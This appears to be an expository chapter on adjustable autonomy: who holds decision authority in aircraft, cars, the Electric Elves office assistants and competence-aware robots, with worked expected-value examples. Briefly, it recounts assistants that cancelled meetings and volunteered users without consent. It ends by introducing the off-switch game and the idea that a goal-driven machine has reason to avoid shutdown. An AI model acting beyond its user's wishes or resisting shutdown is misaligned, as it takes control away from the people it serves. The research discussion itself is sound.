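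The outcome values depend partly on whose interests count, which expected-value theory cannot settle. The shop values a right refund at 10, but a customer who is denied one may consider the loss much larger. If counting that loss raises the cost of a false alarm from 10 to 25, the clerk has the higher expected value even when 5% of refunds are wrong, because the program's extra false alarms then cost 0.95 per refund, while its advantage in misses is still worth 0.75.

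### The rejected take-off

Sheridan and Parasuraman's inputs cover whether a response is right but include no separate term for how long it takes, which matters when an engine fails during take-off. Pilots use a decision speed, *V1*, that depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the standard rule is to stop; at or above V1, it is to take off and make an emergency landing.

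The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide, and begin to stop. In an example from BCA (2019), an aviation magazine, starting to stop two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet to the distance and puts the aircraft off the end of the runway. The symptoms can also be confusing. OGHFA's *Rejected Takeoff*, part of a guide to human factors in flight safety, cites an analysis of 74 rejected take-offs that ended in overruns. In a number of them, crews were unsure whether the aircraft could fly, or heard bangs and felt vibrations they could not identify.

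Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, built a probability model of this decision. *Adaptive Automation* sets out its three main assumptions. First, a sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure, but the alert may be false. Second, the pilot may hesitate to say whether the alert is right, or may misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. Third, wrong decisions and late decisions cause losses that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki calculates the expected loss under each arrangement, given that an alert has sounded.

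Inagaki finds that who should have authority depends on speed. Far below V1, the pilot should have it. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate because they are unsure whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the best choice depends on the situation. In a 2000 paper, he concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

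A much simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the aircraft is still below V1 and the computer stops it at every alert, but 10% of alerts are false. The pilot always decides correctly eventually, but hesitates 20% of the time.

| | Loss from a needless stop | Loss from hesitation | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
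| Almost at V1 | 30 | 100 | 3 | 20 |

Far below V1, the pilot has time to think and should decide, because their judgment is better than the computer's. Just below V1, hesitation can put the aircraft off the runway, so the computer's immediate response is better even though it is sometimes wrong. If this pilot never hesitated, their expected loss would be 0 at either speed and they should keep authority throughout. Whether the computer should have authority therefore depends on the speed, how often real pilots hesitate, and how often the alert is false.

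Inagaki also examined what it would take for the pilot to keep authority at all times. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that showing "Go" or "Abort" works better. But Inagaki reports that, in their experiments, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

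### When a machine takes over

Inagaki's conclusion conflicts with a common principle of *human-centred automation*, that a person must always have final authority, but some existing systems already depart from that principle. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a system for combat aircraft that tells the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot does not respond vigorously, the computer takes control and pulls up itself. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale, because the pilot has a short time to act first. Inagaki and his colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces an action and performs it at once. They intended it for emergencies when there is no time for a veto but an unexplained action might confuse the person.

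The time available to respond varies greatly between vehicles. An airliner's collision-avoidance system issues its instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact, and the driver may have little training. The case for automatic action is therefore stronger in cars. Even with more time, crews can make bad decisions. In 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew followed its system's instruction to descend and the other descended against its system's instruction to climb. But giving machines more authority also has risks. Sheridan and Nadler note that crews have caused disasters both by switching automation off in an emergency and by leaving it on.

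Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare warning a driver with braking automatically when the computer itself can err. The car ahead slows sharply and the driver does nothing. To help, the computer must recognise the danger, with probability d, and recognise that the driver is not braking, with probability n. If these two functions fail independently and the brakes work, then

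probability that automatic braking prevents the accident = d n,

probability that a warning prevents it = d n r,

where r is the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. With d = 0.95, n = 0.99 and r = 0.7, automatic braking prevents 94% of such accidents and a warning prevents 66%. Braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because r cannot exceed 1.

False alarms are equally frequent in both designs, but their consequences differ. An unnecessary warning annoys the driver and may lead them to distrust the system, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause the car behind to crash into them. Suppose p is the probability that the situation is dangerous when the driver is not braking, f is the probability that the computer sees danger in a safe situation, A is the loss from an accident, and X is the extra cost of false braking over a false warning. Automatic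 braking then has the higher expected value when

p d (1 − r) A > (1 − p) f X.

This has the same form as the rule for choosing between a person and a machine. The computer can reduce f by gathering evidence for longer before it decides, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this makes warnings less useful because the driver has less time to react.

They also consider a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer can give a warning, block the steering completely, or make the steering wheel stiffer. Blocking prevents the most accidents, but it stops a safe lane change if the computer is mistaken. If the computer stiffens the wheel by mistake, the driver can still turn it by pushing harder.

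In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept having their steering blocked, even though blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. The experimenters assumed an error-free computer, so the drivers were not reacting to mistaken blocks. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting the driver take authority back from the machine, as the stiffened wheel does.

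## Handing decisions back and forth: the Electric Elves office assistants

Unlike a pilot just below V1, someone making an office decision usually has time to ask, but the person who knows the answer may not reply. *Adjustable autonomy* is a system's ability to change, while it runs, which decisions it makes itself and which it hands to someone else. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California tested the idea in its own daily work with the Electric Elves, a team of software assistants. Each person had one, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how a Friday tracked its user through their calendar, their computer activity and a GPS receiver. It could postpone meetings, offer its user as a speaker and order lunch.

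Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually had better information, so asking led to better decisions. But questions interrupted the user, and the other attendees might be kept waiting in the meeting room until the user answered.

### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first version of Friday learned from its user. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which reach a choice through a series of branching questions. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday could take it without asking.

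If the second tree chose to ask, Friday waited for as long as it took. Colleagues turned up to meetings and wasted their time because no answer came. The group then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday followed the first tree. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, an article first published in 2002, describe four failures that followed:

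- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the limit had passed.

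The time limit gave a decision back to a program that had already learned not to make it alone. The 50 postponements happened instead because Friday's learned rule, which it applied correctly each time, ignored the nuisance to the other people in the meeting. One long postponement would have been better, but Friday did not plan ahead.

### Planning the whole sequence

The remedy was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. Some steps give the decision to a person or to the assistant, possibly with a time limit. Others change the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually by postponing something. The sequence ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it. If H is the human, A the assistant and D a delay, the failed version always used H(5)A, in which the assistant asks, waits five minutes and then decides. A longer strategy is HDHA, in which the assistant asks,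 postpones the meeting, asks again and finally decides by itself.

The expected utility of a strategy, which is its expected value to the team, is

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt,

where the integral runs over all times t from 0 onwards. It has three parts:

- EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made at time t by whoever then holds it. It counts both how often they err and how much their errors cost.
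- P(t) describes when a reply is likely to come. The area under its curve up to a given time is the probability of a reply by then.
- W(t) is the cost to the team of having no decision until time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline after which further delay does no more harm.

If the assistant asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the formula splits in two:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no reply by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)],

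where the integral now runs from 0 to T. A delay has a fixed cost and moves the team back along the curve of waiting costs. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next minute costs only as much as a minute of indecision a quarter of an hour before the start. The team still bears any waiting costs from before the postponement.

### Waiting for the clerk

The refund agent can show how the strategies compare. Its own decision is worth 4.5, and that of a perfect reviewer is worth 7.5 after the cost of the check. Suppose the reviewer is a clerk who replies after an hour with probability 0.7, and otherwise has gone home and replies the next day. Keeping the customer waiting costs 1 for an hour and 20 for a day. (The probabilities and waiting costs are invented.) Then

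decide now = 4.5,

ask and wait for ever = 0.7 × (7.5 − 1) + 0.3 × (7.5 − 20) = 0.8,

ask, then decide after an hour = 0.7 × (7.5 − 1) + 0.3 × (4.5 − 1) = 5.6.

The agent should therefore ask, but stop waiting after an hour. It could also postpone the decision at that point by sending the customer a small voucher and promising an answer the next day. The voucher would cost 3 but reduce the cost of the rest of the wait from 19 to 2. The table also shows what happens if a wrong refund costs 500 instead of 100.

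| Strategy | Wrong refund costs 100 | Wrong refund costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 4.5 | −15.5 |
| Ask and wait for ever | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ask, then decide after an hour | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Ask, postpone after an hour, keep waiting | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When errors are serious, the time limit is worse than waiting indefinitely, because it forces the agent to take a decision it makes badly. Scerri and colleagues explain the first version's failures the same way. A fixed limit works well when the assistant's decisions are about as good as its user's, but very badly when the user's decisions are worth ten times as much.

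A time limit is useful only if something changes while the agent waits. Each minute of delay may do more harm than the last, as when people gather in a meeting room, or a long silence may suggest that the clerk has gone home. Suppose instead that the clerk is always expected to take ten more minutes to reply, however long the agent has already waited, and that each minute lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1. The expected loss from further waiting is then always 1, while the clerk's decision is worth 3 more than the agent's, so the agent should keep waiting. If each minute lowers the value by 0.5, the expected loss is 5 and the agent should not have asked at all.

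Postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a person who is very unlikely to reply will probably not use the extra time and one who replies quickly does not need it. Scerri and colleagues also prove that any number of postponements is optimal under some combination of costs, reply times and decision qualities, so no fixed number is best everywhere.

To test how often it helps to transfer control more than once, the researchers generated random cases with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and a penalty for waiting that rose exponentially. The best strategy had more than one transfer in 70% of cases. When the penalty rose very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When it rose fast, it was usually best to give that person a brief chance and then take the decision back. Longer sequences of transfers were most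 useful when the penalty rose at a moderate rate. Horvitz didn't need them for his email assistant, LookOut, because he assumed in its model that the user would answer promptly.

### From strategies to a policy

A fixed sequence cannot adapt to new information, such as the user walking back into the building. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe therefore modeled the problem as a Markov decision process. In its basic form, the state consists of who holds the decision, whether they have replied and the time. The assistant can transfer control, postpone or wait. The reward falls by the increase in W over each period without a decision, and by a separate penalty for each postponement. A reply adds the expected quality of that person's decision. The process ends with a reply or at the deadline.

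The model for meetings also included the user's location and the number of earlier postponements, which gave about 2,800 states per meeting. It assigned an infinite cost to a fourth postponement, so Friday could never repeat the series of 50 postponements. It also assigned a higher cost to asking by mobile phone than to asking through a window on the user's computer screen. It treated any reply as correct.

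Chalupsky and colleagues describe one of the resulting policies. If the user is not there five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent at the starting time, it waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. On the ten-level scale, Friday starts below level 6, because nothing happens without the user, and finishes at level 7, because it acts and then informs people. Its autonomy changes over time, so a single level would describe only one moment of it.

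When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, the number of states in which Friday asked its user rose and then fell. If the penalty is small, a mistaken postponement does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. If it is very large, postponing is clearly the wrong choice, and Friday again has little need to ask. The user's judgment is most useful when the penalty is between these extremes.

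Users could also overrule the calculation with constraints, which gave them a form of control that did not depend on answering at the right moment. Some forbade their Friday assistants to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user could forbid any action except asking in a given situation. The planner gave priority to obeying prohibitions, then to satisfying requirements, and last to expected value. If every action in a state was forbidden, it avoided any action that might lead to that state. Ten constraints collected from all the users ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states, but still left the planner a very large number of possible strategies.

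### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running day and night. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled. Fridays usually made at least half of those changes on their own, and people made the rest.

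After the change to planned policies, none of the earlier catastrophic mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is good evidence that the new version was safer, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in the designers' own research group, with no second group using another method at the same time.

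Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe also calculated the value of the simple strategies, using estimated reply times of five minutes for a user in the office and an hour for one reached on a handheld computer. Some of their results are below.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide now | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
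| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking is worth much less when the user is away, and in the last case it gains nothing. Asking and waiting forever is worth −277 in the first case and about −60 million in the second. These figures are so large because the model's penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they should not be read as measurements of harm in an office. The planned policies broadly matched the best simple strategies, except that many of them began with two postponements. The simple model did not include postponements because it assumed that the user stayed in one place.

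Choosing a speaker for the group's research meetings needed less planning. Fridays submitted bids saying whether their users were able and willing to speak, and an auctioneer agent either picked the winner or left the choice to the team leader. The agent chose in five of seven auctions, and a person chose in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Since the costs and the pattern of bids hardly varied, the model implied that one strategy would suffice for every auction. The researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code for "ask, then decide" and replayed three auctions from their logs. The short program closed the auctions with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the planner.

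The assistants also changed how people behaved. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page all day. In a later article, also called *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) include privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons. The model's costs do not cover these effects.

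### When attention takes time

Friday's user can answer a question as soon as they see it, but someone taking over a moving robot or a level 3 car first needs to understand where it is and what it is doing. *Mixed-Initiative Decision Theoretic Planning for Cooperative Control* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and Beynier, 2009) builds a model around the delay this causes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues) sets out a version of that model called a *mixed Markov decision process*.

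It combines two ordinary Markov decision processes, one for the robot and one for its supervisor. Both have the same states and goals but different actions. The combined state is a pair (s, i), where s is the situation and i is the supervisor's level of attention, from 0 to n. A level might stand for how often the supervisor looks at the robot. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and the supervisor can drive only at level n, but control can return to the robot at any moment. Each choice also has two parts: a physical action x by whoever is in control, and a request y to raise, lower or keep the level of attention. The value of a state is

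V(s, i) = max [R(s) − Cost(x, y, i) + Σ T(s′, i′ | s, i, x, y) V(s′, i′)],

where the maximum is over the available pairs (x, y) and T is the probability of moving to the new situation and attention level. Since T covers attention as well, a request can fail because the supervisor is busy or refuses.

The robot must therefore ask before it needs help. Suppose the supervisor's attention starts at level 0, must reach level 2, and rises one level with probability 0.8 each time the robot asks. If the robot starts asking two steps before a difficult patch, the supervisor will be ready with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Starting three steps before raises this to 0.896. If the penalty for arriving without a ready supervisor is 20, the earlier start reduces the average penalty by 5.12, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for the extra attention is smaller than that. The planner needs these probabilities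 in advance, whereas competence-aware systems learn from a person's feedback which level of autonomy suits each situation.

Mouaddib and colleagues tried the method on a small wheeled robot that had to photograph three places on a 7 × 7 grid with some cluttered areas. The robot drove itself through the clear areas and asked an operator for help in the cluttered ones. The operator could ignore the request, or take over and do something the plan did not recommend. The robot could continue in either case, because a policy has an action for every state, including those the planner would not have chosen. The trial showed that the plan works on a real machine, but did not measure how much operator time it saved.

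Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, extend the state further to include who has the initiative, how the other party is likely to respond, and whether the task is going normally or recovering from a problem. They prove that the result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard methods can solve it. For example, a robot whose supervisor is losing interest might ask for confirmation now, partly to keep them engaged for a later step that only the human can handle, such as crossing a snowy bridge.

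## Robots that choose their own level of autonomy: competence-aware systems

The planners for Friday and the wheeled robot needed probabilities that nobody has in advance for a robot that will work for months among strangers. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that estimates these probabilities as it runs. A *competence-aware system* records when a person approves, refuses or overrides its actions, and uses the record to choose a level of autonomy for each new action.

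### Three models in one plan

The *domain model* describes the task as a Markov decision process with costs in place of rewards, where the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer account, takes as its main example a self-driving car stuck behind a parked truck. The car can stop and wait, edge out to see whether anything is coming, or pass the truck in the oncoming lane.

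The *autonomy model* contains a list of levels, the cost of operating at each one, and an *autonomy profile*, which gives the levels the system may use for each action in each state. The profile can include permanent limits, such as a law against autonomous driving near schools, and provisional ones that a person may later lift.

The *feedback model* describes the signals the person can give, the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level, the burden on them of helping, and the likely result if they take over. The system learns the signal probabilities and the results of takeovers from experience. Its designers supply the rest, including the probability that the system's own actions succeed.

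Each state in the combined model includes the autonomy level of the previous action, because a driver who is watching the road may react differently from one who is reading. Each choice consists of an action and a level, so "overtake under supervision" and "overtake alone" are separate options.

### Four levels and their transition rules

The original example has four levels. In the table, P(s′) is the probability that the robot's own action leads to state s′, and H(s′) is the probability that the person's action does.

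| Level | What the person does | Probability of reaching s′ |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | H(s′) |
| Verified autonomy | Approves or refuses beforehand | P(approve) × P(s′), plus P(refuse) if s′ is the present state |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and can take over | P(no override) × P(s′) + P(override) × H(s′) |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | P(s′) |

Verified autonomy is level 5 on the ten-level scale. After a refusal the robot stays where it is and has to choose something else.

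Suppose a car's attempts to pass an obstruction succeed 80% of the time, and a driver who takes over always gets past. If the driver overrides 10% of attempts, the car gets past under supervision with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. This assumes that the driver is no more likely to override a bad attempt than a good one. If every override came during an attempt that was about to fail, the probability would be 0.9. The rule therefore undervalues a person who notices things the robot cannot, unless the designers add those things to the state. The designers can also write a different rule, since each level can have its own transition probabilities in the general model.

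### Competence as the cheapest level

The expected total cost of taking action a at level l in state s is

Q(s, a, l) = C + μ + ρ + Σ P_l(s′) V(s′),

where C is the cost of the action itself, μ is the cost of operating at that level, ρ is the cost to the person, P_l(s′) is the probability from the table, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onwards. Designers can give the three immediate costs different weights. The planner chooses the permitted combination of action and level with the lowest total.

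The system's *competence* for an action in a state is the level of autonomy with the lowest Q, calculated with the person's true feedback probabilities. This differs from the word's ordinary meaning, ability.

Suppose 90% of the refund agent's proposed refunds match an order record. The agent is right on 99% of those and 59% of the rest, so it is still right 95% of the time overall. A clerk who handles a refund from scratch spends time worth 6. (The new figures are invented.) The table shows how much more each level costs per refund than a free and perfect decision, if the clerk is careful. The table omits the supervised level because a payment goes through at once.

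| Level | Matching order record | No matching record |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 6 | 6 |
| Verified autonomy | 2 | 2 |
| Unsupervised autonomy | 1 | 41 |

The agent should pay matching refunds without asking and ask about the others, which costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average. Always asking costs 2 and never asking costs 5, so using the same autonomy level for all refunds would cost more.

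The highest level of autonomy that a person permits may not have the lowest expected cost. In one simulation, Basich and colleagues set the cost to a driver at 10 for driving, 2 for approving a manoeuvre and 1 for supervising it, plus 3 for a refusal and 10 for an override. Suppose a driver approves 95% of overtakes when the car asks, but overrides 30% when supervising. Supervised autonomy then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. Verified autonomy, in which the car asks first, has an expected cost of 2 + 0.05 × (3 + 10) = 2.65, even if the driver performs every refused overtake by hand.

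Competence also depends on who the person is. Suppose a distrustful clerk refuses every refund that lacks a matching record and then handles it from scratch. Verified autonomy now has a cost of 2 + 6 = 8 for these refunds, so the level with the lowest cost is no autonomy, although the agent has not changed. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) stress that competence is a property of the human and machine together and depends partly on what the human believes the machine can do.

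The levels do not have to follow a single order. The original paper orders them for convenience, but its theory only requires specifying which levels the system can move between. In the 2022 version, one level ranks above another only if it does so for every task. A shop might let its agent issue refunds in store credit on its own, or in cash after approval. Each could be cheaper for some refunds, so neither would rank above the other. This makes it difficult to measure autonomy with one number.

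### Permission to try a new level

A system that has never worked unsupervised has no data on how people react when it does. It has to experiment, but trying more autonomy at random could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore use *gated exploration*, in which the system needs a person's permission before it tries a level outside its autonomy profile.

The system first picks at random from its current level and the adjacent ones, with lower-cost levels more likely. In the 2022 version, the chance of picking a level is proportional to e^(−Q), where Q is the level's cost. Suppose the refund agent is at the verified level for matching refunds, and the costs are 6 for no autonomy, 2 for the verified level and 1 for unsupervised autonomy. The agent then picks unsupervised autonomy about 73% of the time, the verified level 27% of the time, and no autonomy 0.5% of the time. If the profile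 already includes the chosen level, nothing changes. If not, the agent asks the clerk and adds the level for that kind of refund only if the clerk agrees.

These percentages depend on the units used to measure cost. If the shop used units a tenth as large, the costs would be 60, 20 and 10, and the agent would pick the level with the lowest cost more than 99.99% of the time. In their experiments, Basich and colleagues also raised the chance of picking levels that the system had not picked recently.

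A competence-aware system is *level-safe* if its profile contains only levels that the person would allow. A system that starts level-safe and uses gated exploration stays level-safe, because it adds a level only with the person's consent. The value of this guarantee depends on how well the person judges which levels to allow.

### When the system finds the best level

A system is *level-optimal* if it uses the lowest-cost level of autonomy in every state. Basich and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a competence-aware system eventually becomes level-optimal. If the person's answers in each situation follow fixed probabilities, then by the law of large numbers the system's estimates approach those probabilities as answers accumulate. The value of one more answer falls towards zero, because it would hardly ever change the choice of level. The system then stops exploring and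 uses the level with the lowest estimated cost, which by now also has the lowest true cost.

The proof needs several conditions:

- The person's answers depend only on the current situation, action and level, together with the level just before, and the probabilities stay the same over time.
- The person usually gives the same answer in the same situation.
- The system encounters every combination of state and action often enough to learn about it.
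- The person would permit the best level, and every level on the way to it.

The last condition can fail. For example, a passenger might be happy for a car to drive alone but refuse to supervise it. A car that starts at the verified level can then never reach the unsupervised level, because it moves only one level at a time and the supervised level lies between them.

The theorem describes the long run and does not say how many answers the system needs. Basich and colleagues used simulations to find out.

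### Simulated robots and cars

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* includes two experiments with a simulated delivery robot, each with 10 trials. The robot needed about 275 feedback signals in one and 375 in the other. When it repeated a single task, it performed 41.7% of its actions unsupervised at the start. This share fell to 12.5% by episode 25, when the method would have seemed to make the robot less autonomous, but rose to 87.5% by episode 150. By then the robot no longer used the two middle levels of autonomy, so a person performed the other 12.5% of the actions.

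The robot tends to stop using the middle levels once it can predict the person's answers. Supervising a manoeuvre wastes the driver's time if they never override it, and if they always override it, they might as well perform it from the start. Verified and supervised autonomy are useful mainly when the robot cannot predict the answer or the person will not permit a higher level. The refund agent should keep asking about refunds without a matching record because the clerk can tell which ones are right and the agent cannot.

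The 2022 article describes simulated car journeys through Amherst, Massachusetts. At first, the car could drive unsupervised only on clear roads, and needed supervision or more human involvement at junctions and obstructions. The simulated drivers gave the correct signal 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, not counting signals that were correct by chance. With all three, the car learned to use the best level of autonomy in every state it could reach, though it needed about twice as many signals with the 80% driver. On one fixed route, after fewer than 40 signals, its cost was clearly lower than that of a car that always drove under supervision.

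The car also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where it often needed help because of pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. A planner that fixed the route before choosing the levels of autonomy would have missed this way to reduce the need for help.

In a second simulation, the car had to drive around a parked vehicle. The simulation left out verified autonomy because asking for approval every second could itself be dangerous. The car needed just over 100 overrides to find the best level in every state it could reach.

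These results show that the learning method works when people behave as the model assumes, but the simulations were easy in two respects. The simulated drivers followed rules that made either the lowest or the highest level best in every situation, so the car never had to learn that a middle level was best. The program also granted permission for a new level automatically when the estimated probability of an override fell below 15% on the road journeys, or below 5% for the parked vehicle. A real person might grant permission too early or never. The always-supervised car was also a weak baseline, since it could not change its level at all. The simulations did not compare the method with other forms of adjustable autonomy, such as the transfer-of-control strategies used in Friday.

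### When the person misjudges the machine

Random mistakes by the person only slow the system's learning. In one set of trips, the simulated driver started out 60% consistent and improved by 10 percentage points per trip. The car learned about as quickly as it did with drivers who were 90% or 100% consistent throughout. A steady bias is a bigger problem because more feedback only reinforces it.

Suppose a clerk trusts the refund agent so little that they reject even matching refunds and redo them from scratch. Letting the agent pay these refunds alone would cost only 1 each, but the clerk will never permit that. The agent therefore leaves them to the clerk at a cost of 6 each. The theorem does not apply because the agent can never reach the best level of autonomy.

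Too much trust can do more damage. Suppose the agent's designers wrongly believe that 99% of its refunds are right whether or not a record matches, and the clerk approves every request without reading it. For refunds without a matching record, the agent estimates a cost of 1 for issuing the refund alone, 3 for asking first and 6 for leaving the work to the clerk. It asks for permission to issue these refunds alone, and the clerk agrees. The actual cost is 41 per refund, compared with 6 if the clerk had handled them.

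The clerk in this example is perfectly consistent, never changes their behaviour, and permits the level that the agent calculates to be best. The agent is both level-safe and level-optimal by its own calculations. The losses do not correct it, because the basic model learns how people respond but does not revise the agent's estimate of its own success.

Basich and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the domain model is roughly correct wherever the system may act alone, and that the person understands the system well enough to stop anything it cannot do. They suggest training people beforehand and giving them standard criteria for feedback. These measures would help the clerk who does not know how often the agent errs, but might not help the one who knows and still does not read the requests.

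People also override machines for reasons unrelated to the machine's ability. In one example from the 2022 article, a car is waiting safely for oncoming traffic when its driver takes over because other cars are queuing behind. The car learns to predict this and may hand over control at the start. Its competence, in the technical sense, falls even though it was driving well.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes a different basis for competence, *machine self-confidence*. The machine assesses its knowledge of the world and of itself, and its ability to reason about tasks and carry them out. An accurate self-assessment could reveal the refund agent's errors even if the clerk is careless. But a machine cannot assess a danger it cannot detect, such as black ice that a car's sensors miss. Human feedback can cover such cases, so the two approaches could complement each other.

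### Missing information and changing operators

Later work by the same group relaxes several of the original assumptions. One problem is that consistent feedback can look random to a robot that lacks the relevant information. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that asks a person for permission to open closed doors and gets it half the time. Once the robot takes the size of the door into account, it finds that the person always approves light doors and refuses heavy ones.

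Basich and colleagues automate this discovery. Their system looks for situations where it has seen enough examples but still cannot confidently predict the person's answer. It then searches the sensor data for a feature that its planner does not yet use and that separates the approvals from the refusals. It adds the feature if this improves its predictions on examples set aside for testing.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered packages around a campus. In one building, door colour matched door size exactly, but the robot still identified the features that the simulated person used. With varied tasks, it came close to using the best level in every state. With a single repeated task, the standard version used the best level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited, while the improved version scored more than 40 percentage points higher. Even the improved version failed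 to find the missing feature for crosswalks in that test, because its route included only one crosswalk. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues also tested the approach on a physical mobile robot in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*.

Data from a prototype self-driving car suggest why such a method is necessary. Basich and colleagues analysed when two safety drivers overrode the car by braking or accelerating while it drove under supervision. One feature of the situation correlated with one type of override at −0.17 for the first driver and −0.55 for the second. No other feature correlated more strongly with any type of override for either driver. A model of one driver's feedback may therefore predict another's badly, and the features experts had chosen for the car left much of both drivers' behaviour unexplained.

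The original model also assumes a single person whose behaviour does not change. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) add the operator's condition to the state, such as whether they are tired, busy or on a poor connection. In their example, a robot can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice, which an expert operator can do and an apprentice cannot. The original model does not distinguish between the two operators, so it assumes that any operator succeeds about half the time, and the robot always heads for a less valuable destination. Under the new model, the robot crosses the ice when the expert is on duty, and hands over control only for the icy part.

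They also simulated a drone that photographs four places with the help of an operator who is sometimes busy. The new model learned to use the best level in 100% of states, compared with 78% for the original. In a separate comparison, both models planned with full knowledge of their competence:

| | Value of the task | Cost to operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 260 | 144 | 116 |
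| Model with operator's condition | 213 | 24 | 188 |

The new model got less from the task itself but used far less of the operators' time, so its advantage depends on what that time is worth. If it were worth a quarter as much, the same behaviour would give totals of 224 for the original model and 206 for the new one, although the new planner would probably then ask for more help. Mahmud and colleagues also assume that the system always knows the operator's condition, which is realistic for a busy signal or a poor connection but less so for tiredness.

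Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to systems that cannot fully observe their situation. This makes feedback harder to use, because a robot that is unsure where it is cannot be sure which situation the person was reacting to. The dissertation also considers people who react to what they expect the machine to do next. For example, a driver might brake because they think the car is about to overtake, and a system that linked the braking only to its current action would draw the wrong conclusion.

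A competence-aware system can choose only from the levels its designers list, so it would miss any useful arrangement they left out. In the 2026 framework by Shekhar and colleagues, designers specify rules for interaction instead of listing levels, and the planner determines when to apply them.

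## The off-switch game: what it is worth to let a human intervene

Competence-aware systems ask for permission because their designers require it. A machine that could bypass its supervisor would need its own reason not to. Most goals seem to give it a reason to bypass the supervisor, because it cannot finish a task once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to do what a person wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the person to know.

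### Three options and one formula

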